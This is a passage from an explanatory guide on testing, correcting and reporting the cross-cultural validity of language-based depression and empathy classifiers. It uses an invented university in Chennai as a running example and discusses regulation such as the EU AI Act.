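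Another reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accepts that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but argues that a biased measure can still show the expected correlations with other variables. It draws on simulations, data from the World Values Survey, and research on intelligence and response styles. For example, if people in poorer countries are more inclined to agree with any statement, a scale on which agreement raises the score will correlate with national income even if the trait doesn't. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and two co-authors answered both replies and maintained that invariance tests fail as a by-product of groups having different averages on scales with fixed endpoints.

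The argument about scale end points is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof of cultural difference. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) similarly argues that the usual test doesn't show why invariance fails. But that doesn't mean outside links can replace the test, because they can't detect a shift that is the same for everyone in a country, and they may themselves result from bias.

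The two sides disagree less than they seem to about classifiers that score individuals. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) rejects the routine use of invariance tests in cross-cultural research, but it traces the tests to concerns about fairness in selecting students and employees, and still regards them as a powerful tool for that purpose. A researcher comparing average distress across thirty countries can therefore cite respectable arguments against requiring scalar invariance. Those arguments don't apply to a university that uses essay scores to decide which students to phone, and according to Sočan, even scalar invariance would not be enough for that use.

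## Correcting or replacing a measure that fails

The easiest correction keeps the classifier and changes only how people interpret its scores. It works when the scores are too high or too low but still rank people in roughly the right order. Other failures require new training data, a different model or a different kind of text, each of which has drawbacks.

### Refitting the line

In the invented example from the preceding section, average distress equalled the classifier's score among Americans, but was 1.5 + 0.4 × score among students in Chennai. The university can use the Chennai line as a correction:

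S′ = 1.5 + 0.4·S

This is called recalibration. A student who scored 5 now gets 3.5, and one who scored 2 gets 2.3. For the 100 students in the example, the calibration error E falls from 0.54 points to zero.

Recalibration doesn't take many people. If the scores and the scatter around the line both have a standard deviation of one point, 100 students are enough to estimate the line to within about 0.2 points at the average score of 3, and within about 0.44 points at a score of 5. With 400 students, both margins halve. The university should test the corrected scores on other students, because any line fits the students it was estimated from a little better than it fits others.

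Recalibration can't improve the ranking. The new scores put the students in the same order as the old ones, so the correlation with distress stays at .37, compared with .71 for Americans in this example. Suppose the counselling service has time to phone 30 of the 100 students. Before the correction, it would phone the 30 who scored 4 or 5. After the correction, no student reaches 4, so the service has to lower its cut-off and phones the same 30 students. About 7 of them have a distress of 4 or more, out of 11 or 12 such students among the 100. Among 100 Americans with the same scores, the same procedure would find about 18 out of 24.

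The corrected scores also inherit any bias in the questionnaire, such as a local habit of choosing low numbers.

### Retraining on local essays

To rank students better, the classifier needs new weights, which it can learn from local essays paired with questionnaire scores. Reported cases give little idea of how many essays this takes. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026), a pilot study, adapted the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire into Pidgin and trained three language models on 432 annotated responses. The largest, GPT-4.1, did best, but a much smaller one, Gemma-3-4B, also improved substantially. *Natural Language Processing for Depression Prediction on Sina Weibo* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, about 527,000 posts by 3,200 people, half of whom had depression.

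Most reported cases lie between these two. Raihan and colleagues compare the accuracy that earlier researchers reported for models trained in the local language with the accuracy of general language models given only instructions or a few examples. The last column shows the best result across seven general models and three kinds of prompt.

| Texts | Labelled texts | F1 of the local model | Best F1 of a general model |
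|---|---|---|---|
| Thai blogs, depression | 33,436 | .78 | .85 |
| Arabic tweets, suicidal thoughts | 14,576 | .96 | .92 |
| Arabic tweets, depression | 10,000 | .95 | .95 |
| Bengali tweets, depression | 3,914 | .76 | .91 |
| Portuguese tweets, suicidal thoughts | 3,788 | .94 | .95 |
| Thai tweets, suicidal thoughts | 2,400 | .93 | .95 |
| Spanish tweets, suicidal thoughts | 1,068 | .79 | .84 |

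The amount of data doesn't explain the differences. A local model reached .93 with 2,400 Thai tweets, while another reached only .78 with 33,436 texts from Thai blogs. Clear labels and an easy task seem to matter at least as much. Most of the labels are for single posts, and scoring a person's depression from one essay is harder. The table favors the general models because the last column shows the best of 21 attempts.

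The university can find out whether more essays would help by training the classifier on 100 local essays, then 200, then 400, and testing each version on the same held-out students. More essays are probably worth paying for if accuracy is still rising at 400, but probably not if it has levelled off at a low value.

### Local essays alone or pooled with American ones

A small calculation shows when local essays are better on their own. Suppose that a marker should have the weight w_US in American essays and w_IN in Indian ones, with the marker and the criterion both standardised. Using the American weight in India gives a squared error of (w_US − w_IN)². Estimating the weight from n Indian writers gives an average squared error of about 1/n, so the local estimate is better once

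n > 1/(w_US − w_IN)²

If a marker's American and local weights differ by 0.1, it takes about 100 local writers before training on them gives a more accurate weight than using the American one. If the weights differ by 0.05, it takes about 400. These figures assume that the American sample is large enough to estimate its own weight precisely and that the markers are unrelated to each other. Local training therefore needs fewer writers for markers whose weights differ a lot between the groups, but most markers probably don't differ that much.

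The university doesn't have to choose one or the other. It can start from the American weights and let local essays change them, which in ridge regression means minimising

Σ(y − ŷ)² + αΣ(w − w_US)²

The penalty now applies to differences from the American weights instead of to large weights. The weights stay close to the American ones when there are few local essays and move to fit the local data when there are many. Fine-tuning an American model on Indian essays does something similar.

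Guda, Garimella and Chhaya (2021), in *EMPATHBERT*, give an example of the trade-off, using gender instead of country. They trained BERT to sort the 2018 news essays into high and low empathy. When the amount of data was equal, training on the same gender helped a little. A model trained only on men's essays classified 64.7 percent of men's essays correctly, compared with 63.1 percent for a model trained on a mixed-gender set of the same size. For women, the figures were 64.6 and 62.2 percent. But a model trained on everyone's essays, about twice as many, did better than the same-gender models, with 69.4 percent for men and 66.1 percent for women.

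If students in Chennai choose lower numbers on the questionnaire than American students, a pooled model can treat "hostel" as a sign of low distress, just as "whilst" lowered the scores in the earlier British example. Subtracting each country's average from its questionnaire scores before training removes the average difference that the model could otherwise learn from such words. The university then has to add a local average back at the end and, as with standardised word counts, can no longer compare the two countries' averages.

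### Why training on a group's own texts can fail

Rai and colleagues trained a model on Black Facebook users, but it did no better on other Black users than a model trained on White users. In a letter in reply, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) suspects that the method caused this result, because researchers normally expect a model to do best on texts like those it learned from, and this one did better on White users. Wang points out that one of the two sets of models used fixed BERT embeddings as input to a regression, and argues that fine-tuning BERT, or using a stronger model such as RoBERTa, could have done much better.

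That may be right, but 434 people per group is a small sample for fine-tuning. De Freitas thinks that people hold back on a public platform, and adds that posts are also harder to interpret because they carry little context.

These explanations lead to different repairs. If Wang is right, a better model might help. If De Freitas is right, the researcher needs private texts, such as an essay that only a counsellor will read. If instead the questionnaire measures depression less reliably in this group, neither would help much. Before paying for thousands of new posts, a researcher could ask a hundred people for a private essay and check whether the existing model does better on those, which would be cheaper.

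### Translation or a multilingual model

An English classifier can't score essays in Tamil. The university can translate the essays into English or use a multilingual model, which has learned from text in many languages and represents those languages in a shared space. Once researchers have fine-tuned such a model on English essays, it can score Tamil essays without translation.

Translation lets the university keep its classifier and whatever it knows about the markers. But translation removes information, and Raihan and colleagues tried to measure how much. They translated all eight of their datasets into English and back into the original language, then had the models score the resulting texts. When the models were instructed to reason step by step, GPT-4o's F1 fell by .07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by .06. Two translations probably do more damage than one, so these results may overstate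 how much performance drops when a model scores English translations.

GPT-4o lost exactly .07 on each of the eight datasets and Claude exactly .06, which is strange because the datasets differ in language, size and topic. Raihan and colleagues also write that the loss was larger for Spanish and Arabic than for Portuguese, which these figures don't show. The direction is plausible, but the size of the loss needs an independent check.

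Translated texts from some countries are also harder to interpret than those from others. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six language models 5,250 accounts that students in 15 countries wrote about emotional events. The accounts date from the 1990s and are all in English, many of them translated. The models chose one of seven emotions for each account, and the correct answer was the emotion the writer had reported. GPT-4o correctly labeled 62 percent of the Chinese accounts and 80 percent of the Austrian ones.

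GPT-4o was more accurate on accounts from Malawi (80 percent) and India (78 percent) than on those from the United States (73 percent) and Sweden (69 percent), so Western accounts weren't always easier. Since every account was in English, the study can't separate cultural differences from the quality of the translation. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a particular country made little difference to its average accuracy, which was between 72 and 75 percent whichever country it was given. But answering as a Chinese person raised its accuracy on the Chinese accounts from about 62 to 67 percent.

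A multilingual model reads the Tamil itself, so it has access to details that a translation would drop, but it can lose the local meaning of words. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, found that the embeddings of emotion words in models such as XLM-RoBERTa were Anglocentric, and that ChatGPT reflected Western norms when it answered in other languages. A model could therefore give a Tamil word for a feeling the meaning of the closest English word. The study tested models available in 2023, and newer ones have been trained on far more text in other languages.

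A multilingual model can also apply a different threshold in each language. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen3 the numbers were 46 and 17. The underrating in Chinese was greatest for posts about moderate and severe depression, so a correction would need a steeper slope as well as a constant added to every Chinese score. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* likewise found that models judged the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese.

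Differences also appear between languages that are much closer to each other. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of people with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam talking for a few sentences about something they were looking forward to. The researchers trained models to predict whether each speaker's own questionnaire score was high or low, using the same 208 samples in every experiment, balanced by age and gender. Accuracy still varied noticeably between English, Spanish and Dutch, perhaps partly because several of the seven models had been trained mostly on English.

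Neither option is clearly better, but the university can compare them easily because its validation sample already includes Tamil essays with questionnaire scores. It can score these essays both ways, compare how well each set of scores correlates with the questionnaire scores, and recalibrate each method separately. It can then use the essays by bilingual students to check whether the same person gets the same score in both languages.

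### Removing markers that only work in one place

Another repair is to delete the markers that don't transfer. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to five uncorrelated markers, each of which correlates with distress at .2 among Americans. Its scores then correlate with distress at √(5 × .04) = .45. In Chennai, four of the markers work just as well, but the fifth correlates with distress at −.1.

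| | Americans | Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| All five markers | .45 | .31 |
| Without the fifth marker | .40 | .40 |

Accuracy rises by .09 in Chennai and falls by .05 at home. The loss isn't always so large. The American lie detector lost no accuracy when it used only "linguistic" word categories, while the Indian one lost 3.5 points.

Validation samples are usually too small to test every marker and delete those whose slopes differ between groups. With 202 people per group and standardised markers, a study will reliably detect a difference in slope only if it is about 0.28 or more, which is larger than most markers' correlations. Some real differences will go unnoticed, and some markers will fail the test by chance.

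A better method combines the test with what the researcher already knows:

1. The candidates are markers that the local experts, the interviews or earlier studies predicted would behave differently.
2. On half of the validation sample, the researcher deletes each candidate in turn and checks how accuracy changes in both groups.
3. The researcher deletes those that help in Chennai and cost little at home, and confirms the result on the other half.

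If groups differ only in their average use of a marker, such as "sorry" used out of courtesy, the researcher can subtract each group's average instead of deleting the word and losing the information it carries. Deleting a marker also leaves related words in place, so a model that can't use "hostel" may learn the same thing from "warden" and "mess". With a fine-tuned language model, researchers have to change the training essays instead, for example by replacing the names of places and politicians with a neutral label, and then retrain the model.

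### Adding age, gender or income to the input

Giving a classifier each writer's demographics might help it account for differences in how groups write. Guda and colleagues' EmpathBERT combines BERT's representation of a news essay with four yes-or-no values: the writer's gender, whether they are 35 or older, whether they earn more than $50,000, and whether they have a bachelor's degree. It then predicts whether empathy or distress is high or low. Adding the demographics improved only the distress predictions, and only slightly, though Guda and colleagues present the results as showing that demographics are important.

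| Input and task | F1 for empathy | F1 for distress |
|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| Essay and the four values | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| Essay and the four values, combined by a small extra network | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Essay and gender only | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Essay only, predicting empathy and distress together | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Adding the four values raised the F1 for distress by 0.6 and lowered it for empathy by 1.1. Accuracy for distress rose from 67.0 to 67.7 percent, a difference of about 13 essays in a collection of 1,860. The best result for distress used no demographic information.

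Adding age and gender to text also gave only a small gain in other data. In *Head versus heart*, Facebook posts predicted depression with a correlation of .312, age and gender alone reached .253, and all three together reached .321. One reason may be that the text already contains much of this demographic information. EmpathBERT's underlying model could predict a writer's gender and age group from the essay with F1 scores of about 64 and 63. A classifier can therefore still pick up gender from the text when gender is left out of the input.

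The main objection to giving a classifier demographic inputs is stereotyping. If a man and a woman hand in the same essay, the classifier may give the woman a higher depression score because women in the training data were more depressed on average. This can be the better estimate statistically, since a noisy score should move towards the group's average, but the students are then judged partly on what other people are like. This matters more when the text is a weak predictor. In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, a model using tweets explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in depression among over 1,000 people, and age and gender alone did slightly better. A classifier that combined all three would mostly be scoring people's age and gender.

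Missing data are a more practical problem. Guda and colleagues left out race because some groups had too few writers. People may also refuse to give demographic information, and guessing a writer's gender or age group from an essay would be wrong about one time in three, given F1 scores like those above. The American categories may not be useful elsewhere. Nearly all students in Chennai are under 35, have no degree yet and earn less than $50,000, so only gender would vary much among EmpathBERT's four values.

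The law also limits this approach. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban would cover separate recalibration lines for men and women as well as demographic inputs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Using such data to check a classifier for bias differs from using them to score people, but it may still need a legal basis.

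### Asking a general language model

A general language model can classify text from instructions alone, without training essays, and the early evidence was encouraging. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of GPT on nearly 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages, using prompts as simple as asking whether a text was positive, neutral or negative. Across 14 comparisons on sentiment, emotions and offensive language, the best version of GPT averaged an F1 of .665, compared with .735 for the best models that other researchers had trained for each dataset.

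The results differed by language, which the averages don't show. GPT and the trained models both scored .75 on the six datasets in English, Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, but on the eight African languages GPT averaged .60 and the trained models .72.

| Language | Best GPT version | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | .646 | .640 |
| Kinyarwanda | .661 | .726 |
| Swahili | .560 | .657 |
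| Yoruba | .681 | .800 |
| Hausa | .682 | .826 |
| Tsonga | .448 | .607 |
| Twi | .505 | .675 |
| Igbo | .622 | .830 |

These models are now old, and Raihan and colleagues got better results in 2026. In their study, general models matched or beat the local model on six of the seven datasets that had a local model. But the study didn't include any African language except Arabic, and most of the work since has also used models from 2024. The most recent models may do much better in Igbo or Twi. A researcher can check this in an afternoon with a few hundred labelled texts.

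General language models may also introduce a Western bias. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that one's parents oppose. The prompts presented the user as coming from one of ten countries. Two other language models rated the advice's individualism from 1 to 5, and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models have learned an outdated picture of the country.

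The exact gaps are doubtful because a rating of advice and a rescaled survey answer aren't on the same scale. For example, the study compares advice on arranged marriage with people's views on divorce. The two rating models also agreed only moderately (r = .575). Moreover, the study is about advice, and a model that gives individualist advice could still recognise distress correctly.

Sakai and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a study in which models chose depression symptoms for people from six countries. The models ranked symptoms in much the same order for every country. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the models closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of 30 settings, but moved GPT-4o further from it. A model that uses the same ranking for everyone might miss depression in a student who writes about exhaustion and her family's expectations. The university can test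 for this by checking whether the model's errors are larger for essays that mention the body or family than for essays that mention sadness.

### Agreement with annotators and with writers

Rathje and colleagues compared GPT with people who had read the texts, as most evaluations do. That is reasonable for a trait such as offensiveness, because a text is offensive if it offends readers. But depression and empathy are traits of the writer, who may feel something that readers don't see.

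*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well other people and language models identify the emotions that writers report in their own posts. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their posts and marked which of 27 emotions, or none, each one expressed. Five language models and six other people then labelled each post. Three of the six people had the same age group, gender and race as the writer. The models matched the writers' labels best but were still often wrong, with an F1 averaged over the emotions of .40, compared with .32 for readers similar to the writer and .28 for other readers. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely helped, and their median F1 stayed at .4.

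A bit of mathematics shows why high agreement with annotators says little about the writers. Let r₁ be the correlation between the model and the annotators, and r₂ the correlation between the annotators and the writers' own reports. The correlation between the model and the writers can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If r₁ is .8, which most researchers would consider excellent, and r₂ is .4, the range runs from −.23 to .87. The model could be better than the annotators or useless, and the only way to find out is to compare it with the writers themselves.

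The annotators' mistakes may also differ between cultures. If American annotators and an American-trained model both misread reserve in an Indian essay as calm, their agreement will look like evidence that the model works in India. Self-reports have errors too, as earlier sections describe, but they are less likely to have this one.

A model can even agree with annotators for the wrong reasons. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested AMALIA, a Portuguese model that the state paid for, on recognising moral appeals to authority in Portuguese translations of English Reddit comments. Pita first gave the model the whole definition and asked for a single answer. Pita then split the definition into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions someone in authority and whether it judges how they use their power, and combined the answers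 with a fixed rule. The difference in F1 between the two approaches is the recovery gap:

Δ = F1(single answer) − F1(combined answers)

When asked for a single answer, AMALIA came within six points of models eight to thirteen times its size. But its answers to the separate questions reproduced only about half of that performance, so it may have relied on words often associated with authority. A larger multilingual model showed no such gap on the same texts. A national model can therefore write a language well without being a good judge of what its speakers mean.

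The same method would suit depression. The university could ask a model separately whether an essay mentions low mood, lost interest, poor sleep or exhaustion, and combine the answers. This would test the model and show which symptoms it misses in Chennai. Pita notes that a small gap doesn't show that scores predict anything outside the text or that the construct is valid in Portuguese, so the university would still have to compare the model's scores with the questionnaire.

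A general language model needs every test that a trained classifier needs, including the accuracy grid, the regression lines for each group and the calibration check. It also needs a few more, because its known problems include unstable results over time and a bias towards socially desirable answers (*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, 2026). A company can update its model without warning, so the university should use a fixed version, record the exact prompt, and repeat the validation before changing either. Recalibration also works for these models, and about a hundred local essays may be enough to correct scores that are consistently too high or too low.

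### From symptom to remedy

The tests often find more than one problem. In that case it makes sense to repair the questionnaire first, because every other repair relies on it, and to recalibrate last, because every other repair changes the scores.

| What the tests show | What to try | What it won't fix |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted interview and the questionnaire disagree | Revise the questionnaire or its translation | Errors of the classifier itself |
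| Scores rank people well but are too high or too low | Refit the intercept and slope on local data | The ranking |
| A model trained on local essays beats the American one | Retrain, starting from the American weights | Essays that reveal little about the trait |
| No model does well on local essays | Ask for longer or more private texts, and check the questionnaire's reliability and spread | A trait that people don't put into writing |
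| A few markers have no link or the opposite link with the trait | Delete them, or refit their weights | Accuracy at home, which may fall |
| A marker is more common in one group at every level of the trait | Subtract each group's average use of it | A difference in slope |
| The same person scores differently in Tamil and English | Compare translation with a multilingual model, and recalibrate each language | Local meanings that both methods lose |
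| Too few local essays to train on | Use a general language model and validate it on the essays there are | The need for a local criterion |
| A model agrees with annotators but not with writers | Judge and recalibrate it against the writers' own reports | Feelings that the text doesn't show |

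## Deciding where the measure may be used and what to report

A repaired classifier may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The university in Chennai could use the same depression scores to compare its students with American ones, to choose whom to phone, or to help decide who gets a place in a hostel. An error that hardly matters when comparing the two groups could do real damage when deciding hostel places.

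### Who a wrong score harms

| Use | Score too high | Score too low | Score uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing average depression between countries | A country gets a reputation for poor mental health | Its health services may get less money | Real differences look smaller |
| Screening students or patients | Healthy people get an unwanted call and perhaps a note on file | Depressed people get no call | Counsellors make nearly random calls |
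| Hiring for empathy or honesty | A weaker candidate takes someone's job | A good candidate loses the job and rarely learns why | The employer runs a lottery and believes it is hiring on merit |
| Detecting distress in chatbot users | Parents or staff read about a crisis that isn't there | Nobody steps in | Both errors are common |
| Estimating a chatbot user's age | A child gets content meant for adults | An adult loses features or has to prove their age | Both errors are common |

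Comparing countries does the least direct harm, because nobody acts on one person's score. But a large sample doesn't reduce bias. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, a study with a million people per country can estimate the gap between two averages to within 0.003 points. If the classifier scores one country 0.8 points too low, that estimate will still be 0.8 points off.

In hiring, a small bias matters more when few applicants succeed. Suppose a classifier scores one group half a standard deviation too low. If the employer invites every applicant who scores above the other group's average, it invites 50 percent of that group and 31 percent of the group scored too low. If it invites only applicants who score high enough to be in the other group's top tenth, it invites 10 percent and 3.7 percent.

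Screening also suffers when a score is unbiased but weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are depressed and the counselling service can phone 100 people. Phoning students at random would reach about 10 of the depressed ones. If scores correlate with the questionnaire at .39, as among White Facebook users, phoning the 100 highest scorers would reach about 26. At .13, as among Black users, it would reach about 14, so the service would have collected a thousand private essays to find four more people than chance. (These figures assume that both scores follow a normal distribution and that the depressed students are the top tenth on the questionnaire.)

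### Missed cases per 1,000

For a yes-or-no classifier, the number of depressed people it misses among 1,000 is

M = 1000 · p · (1 − R)

where p is the share of people who are depressed and R is the recall. The table uses the recall of the word model in the Twitter study.

| Share who are depressed | Missed per 1,000 at the American recall (.53) | Missed per 1,000 at the Nigerian recall (.13) |
|---|---|---|
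| 5% | 23 | 43 |
| 10% | 47 | 87 |
| 20% | 94 | 173 |

At 10 percent, the 95 percent intervals for the recall rates correspond to 35 to 59 missed people at the American rate and 62 to 96 at the Nigerian rate. The rates come from tweets, so we can't use them to predict how the model would do on essays.

The harm to a missed student depends on what the score replaces. If students can still walk into the counselling service and the classifier only adds phone calls, the 87 missed students are no worse off than before, unless staff take a low score as reassurance. If the university stops handing out questionnaires because the classifier is cheaper, it will miss the students whom the questionnaire would have found.

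### Age and distress in ChatGPT

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses automatic detection for both age and distress. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The signals it lists are the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the person gave. These don't include the wording of messages, so the model as described isn't a language-based measure, but it too may rely on signs that work for some users and not others. People who work nights, or who live where school starts at a different hour, may be active at times that are associated with a different age group in the model's training data.

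When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it gives them the version for teenagers. That protects children, but adults lose out wherever the model is less certain, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose a model estimates ages in years and treats anyone it puts under 18 as a teenager. If its errors have a standard deviation of three years in one country and six in another, it treats about 1 percent of 25-year-olds as teenagers in the first country and about 12 percent in the second. It also takes about 16 percent of 15-year-olds for adults in the first country and 31 percent in the second.

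An adult in teen mode can leave it by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. What Persona asks for varies by country, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. TechRadar notes in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that Persona may ask for an official ID, so people the model misjudges have to share more personal information than everyone else. OpenAI's announcement contains no accuracy figures, either overall or by country, language or group.

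The same announcement says that parents can receive a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress, again without accuracy figures. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, outside testers later discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Test accounts aren't real teenagers, so this doesn't give a recall rate, but it does suggest that parents shouldn't assume their child is fine because they haven't received an alert. A mother in Chennai has even less information, because she doesn't know whether the system works for a child who writes about despair in a mixture of Tamil and English.

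More sensitive alerts would have a drawback too, because they would raise more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 100,000 users are in danger in a given week, and a detector finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It raises 180 correct alarms and 998 false ones. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of users in another language, the false alarms rise to 2,994, and only about 1 alarm in 18 is correct. A false alarm can be worse than no alarm for a teenager whose parents would punish her for what she wrote.

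### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both the data behind a system and how people use it. It can apply to a company that sells a classifier to employers in France, but it doesn't apply to a university in Chennai that uses the same classifier to score its own students.

Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including those for certain sensitive uses that the Act lists. The amended text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and statistically suitable for the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. Providers have to examine the data for bias, identify gaps, and formulate their assumptions about what the data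 measure. A classifier trained on data from 75 American crowdworkers would have trouble meeting the data requirements if it were used on job applicants in Romania. The provider could add data rather than start again, because several datasets can meet the requirements together.

Article 10 doesn't specify how many Romanians are enough, or how large a gap in accuracy is acceptable. Technical standards could be more precise, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

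The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A depression test sold as a medical device would probably come under the later date. The amendment also helps researchers test for bias by extending the legal basis in data protection law for some processing that serves to detect it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

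Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the ban as limited to biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. It gives the example of a system that infers emotions from written text to define an article's tone, which falls outside the ban because text isn't biometric data. Scoring a student's depression is a different use, but the same reason applies to essays. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text.

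A European university therefore can't use AI to detect depression from students' voices or the way they type, and the guidelines rule out the medical exception for this. The ban doesn't cover detecting depression from what they write. This difference is hard to justify scientifically. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the grounds that "expression of emotions vary considerably across cultures and situations", and this applies to essays as much as to faces.

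The AI Act's high-risk category for emotion recognition also requires biometric data, so a text classifier becomes high-risk only through its use, for example in sorting job applicants. Choosing students to phone and detecting distress in chatbot users are probably not listed as high-risk uses, but data protection law still applies to both. In 2022, before the AI Act, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, so a regulator could probably apply the same reasoning to text.

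### What professional standards ask

The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations in 2014, treat validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not of the test itself. Evidence that a classifier can compare groups of crowdworkers therefore doesn't support using it to choose employees. Anyone who puts scores to a new use has to justify that use and collect new evidence if necessary.

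Under the standards, developers should also describe the people in a validation sample in as much detail as practical, estimate reliability for each relevant subgroup, and document the evidence for a translated version. This information would give the university most of what it would need to know about an American classifier.

Article 10 makes whoever develops the system responsible, though they may never have met the people it will score, whereas the testing standards give much of the responsibility to the user, who may not know how to run a validation study. This division is harder to apply to free models, because the developer may be a research group that never imagined its depression model being used in recruitment.

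### Models that anyone can download

*The Language-Based Assessment Model Library* (2026) introduces L-BAM, an online collection of trained models that score depression, anxiety, life satisfaction, motives and other constructs from text. The models are available through a free package for the programming language R. In the *L-BAM Tutorial*, the user installs the package, then types a single command with a model's name and some text, such as "I feel down and blue all the time." The command downloads the model and returns a score for the severity of depression.

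Releasing a trained model makes independent testing much easier. Researchers in Lagos or Chennai can check an American model on their own samples without rebuilding it, and if everyone uses the same model, their results are comparable. But release also lets recruiters who have never read the validation study quickly score large numbers of cover letters.

The model returns a score for any text. One of the library's depression models, trained to predict the PHQ-9 questionnaire, gives the single word "hello" a score of 8.96, just below the usual threshold of 10. One word contains almost no information about a person's mood, so the model probably returns something close to the average of its training sample. This score looks the same as one from a long, candid essay. An essay in an unfamiliar variety of English can likewise get a plausible but unfounded score.

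The library relies on users to check for this. Under the L-BAM Library guidelines, users should make sure that the populations in the validation studies match their own case, and test the model on some of their own data, for example 100 of 10,000 texts. A hundred people are enough to check a model that does very well. If the correlation in the new sample is .80, its 95 percent interval runs from about .72 to .86. For a correlation of .39, the interval runs from .21 to .54, so the user would learn that the model works to some extent but not whether it has lost a third of its accuracy.

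Users who have no criterion scores can compare the language of their texts with that of the training texts. Across 68 tests in the library's paper, one measure for this comparison correlated at .38 to .39 with how well models performed on new data. It can warn of a serious mismatch, but it explains only about 15 percent of the variation in performance. It also can't detect when a word that both groups use equally often signals depression in only one of them.

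The library records each model's construct, training data, participants and accuracy, but nobody reviews the models before they appear there. Developers can also share a table of word frequencies from the training texts so that others can check how similar their own texts are, but the table may contain sensitive information about the writers.

### What the report should state

Published work often leaves out what such users need. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers from the past five years on language technology for mental health. Half relied only on standard technical metrics such as accuracy and F1, and 36 percent didn't discuss the limits of their evaluation. For tools that assess people, Arnaout and colleagues propose asking whether scores are stable over time and work equally well across cultures, whether the tool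 improves diagnosis in practice, and whether it leads to labelling bias.

The table shows, with invented figures, what the university could publish about its classifier. The university tested it on 400 students, 200 from schools that taught in English and 200 from schools that taught in Tamil. In each group, 40 students were depressed according to a clinical interview.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
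| Intended use | Choosing students for a voluntary phone call; not for admissions, grades or discipline |
| Training texts | Essays by American crowdworkers from 2019, then 400 essays by students in Chennai |
| People tested | 400 other students, a random sample from the university's list; 52 percent of those invited took part |
| Criterion | PHQ-9 in English or Tamil, with clinical interviews for the cut-off |
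| Accuracy, English-medium schools | r = .45 (.33 to .55); found 26 of 40 depressed students, 65 percent (50 to 78) |
| Accuracy, Tamil-medium schools | r = .30 (.17 to .42); found 16 of 40, 40 percent (26 to 55) |
| Calibration, English-medium schools | Scores 0.1 points too high on average (0.04 too low to 0.24 too high) |
| Calibration, Tamil-medium schools | Scores 0.5 points too low on average (0.36 to 0.64 too low) |
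| Writing conditions | Typed in an exam hall without AI tools |
| No claim about | Essays in Tamil, messages polished with a chatbot, students elsewhere, staff |
| Version and expiry | Model version, date, and when the next validation is due |

The row listing populations for which no claim is made is the easiest to leave out and perhaps the most useful. A reader who sees only the accuracy figures may assume they apply to everyone who writes in English. The list can't name every untested group, so it should start with the groups that people are likely to want to score.

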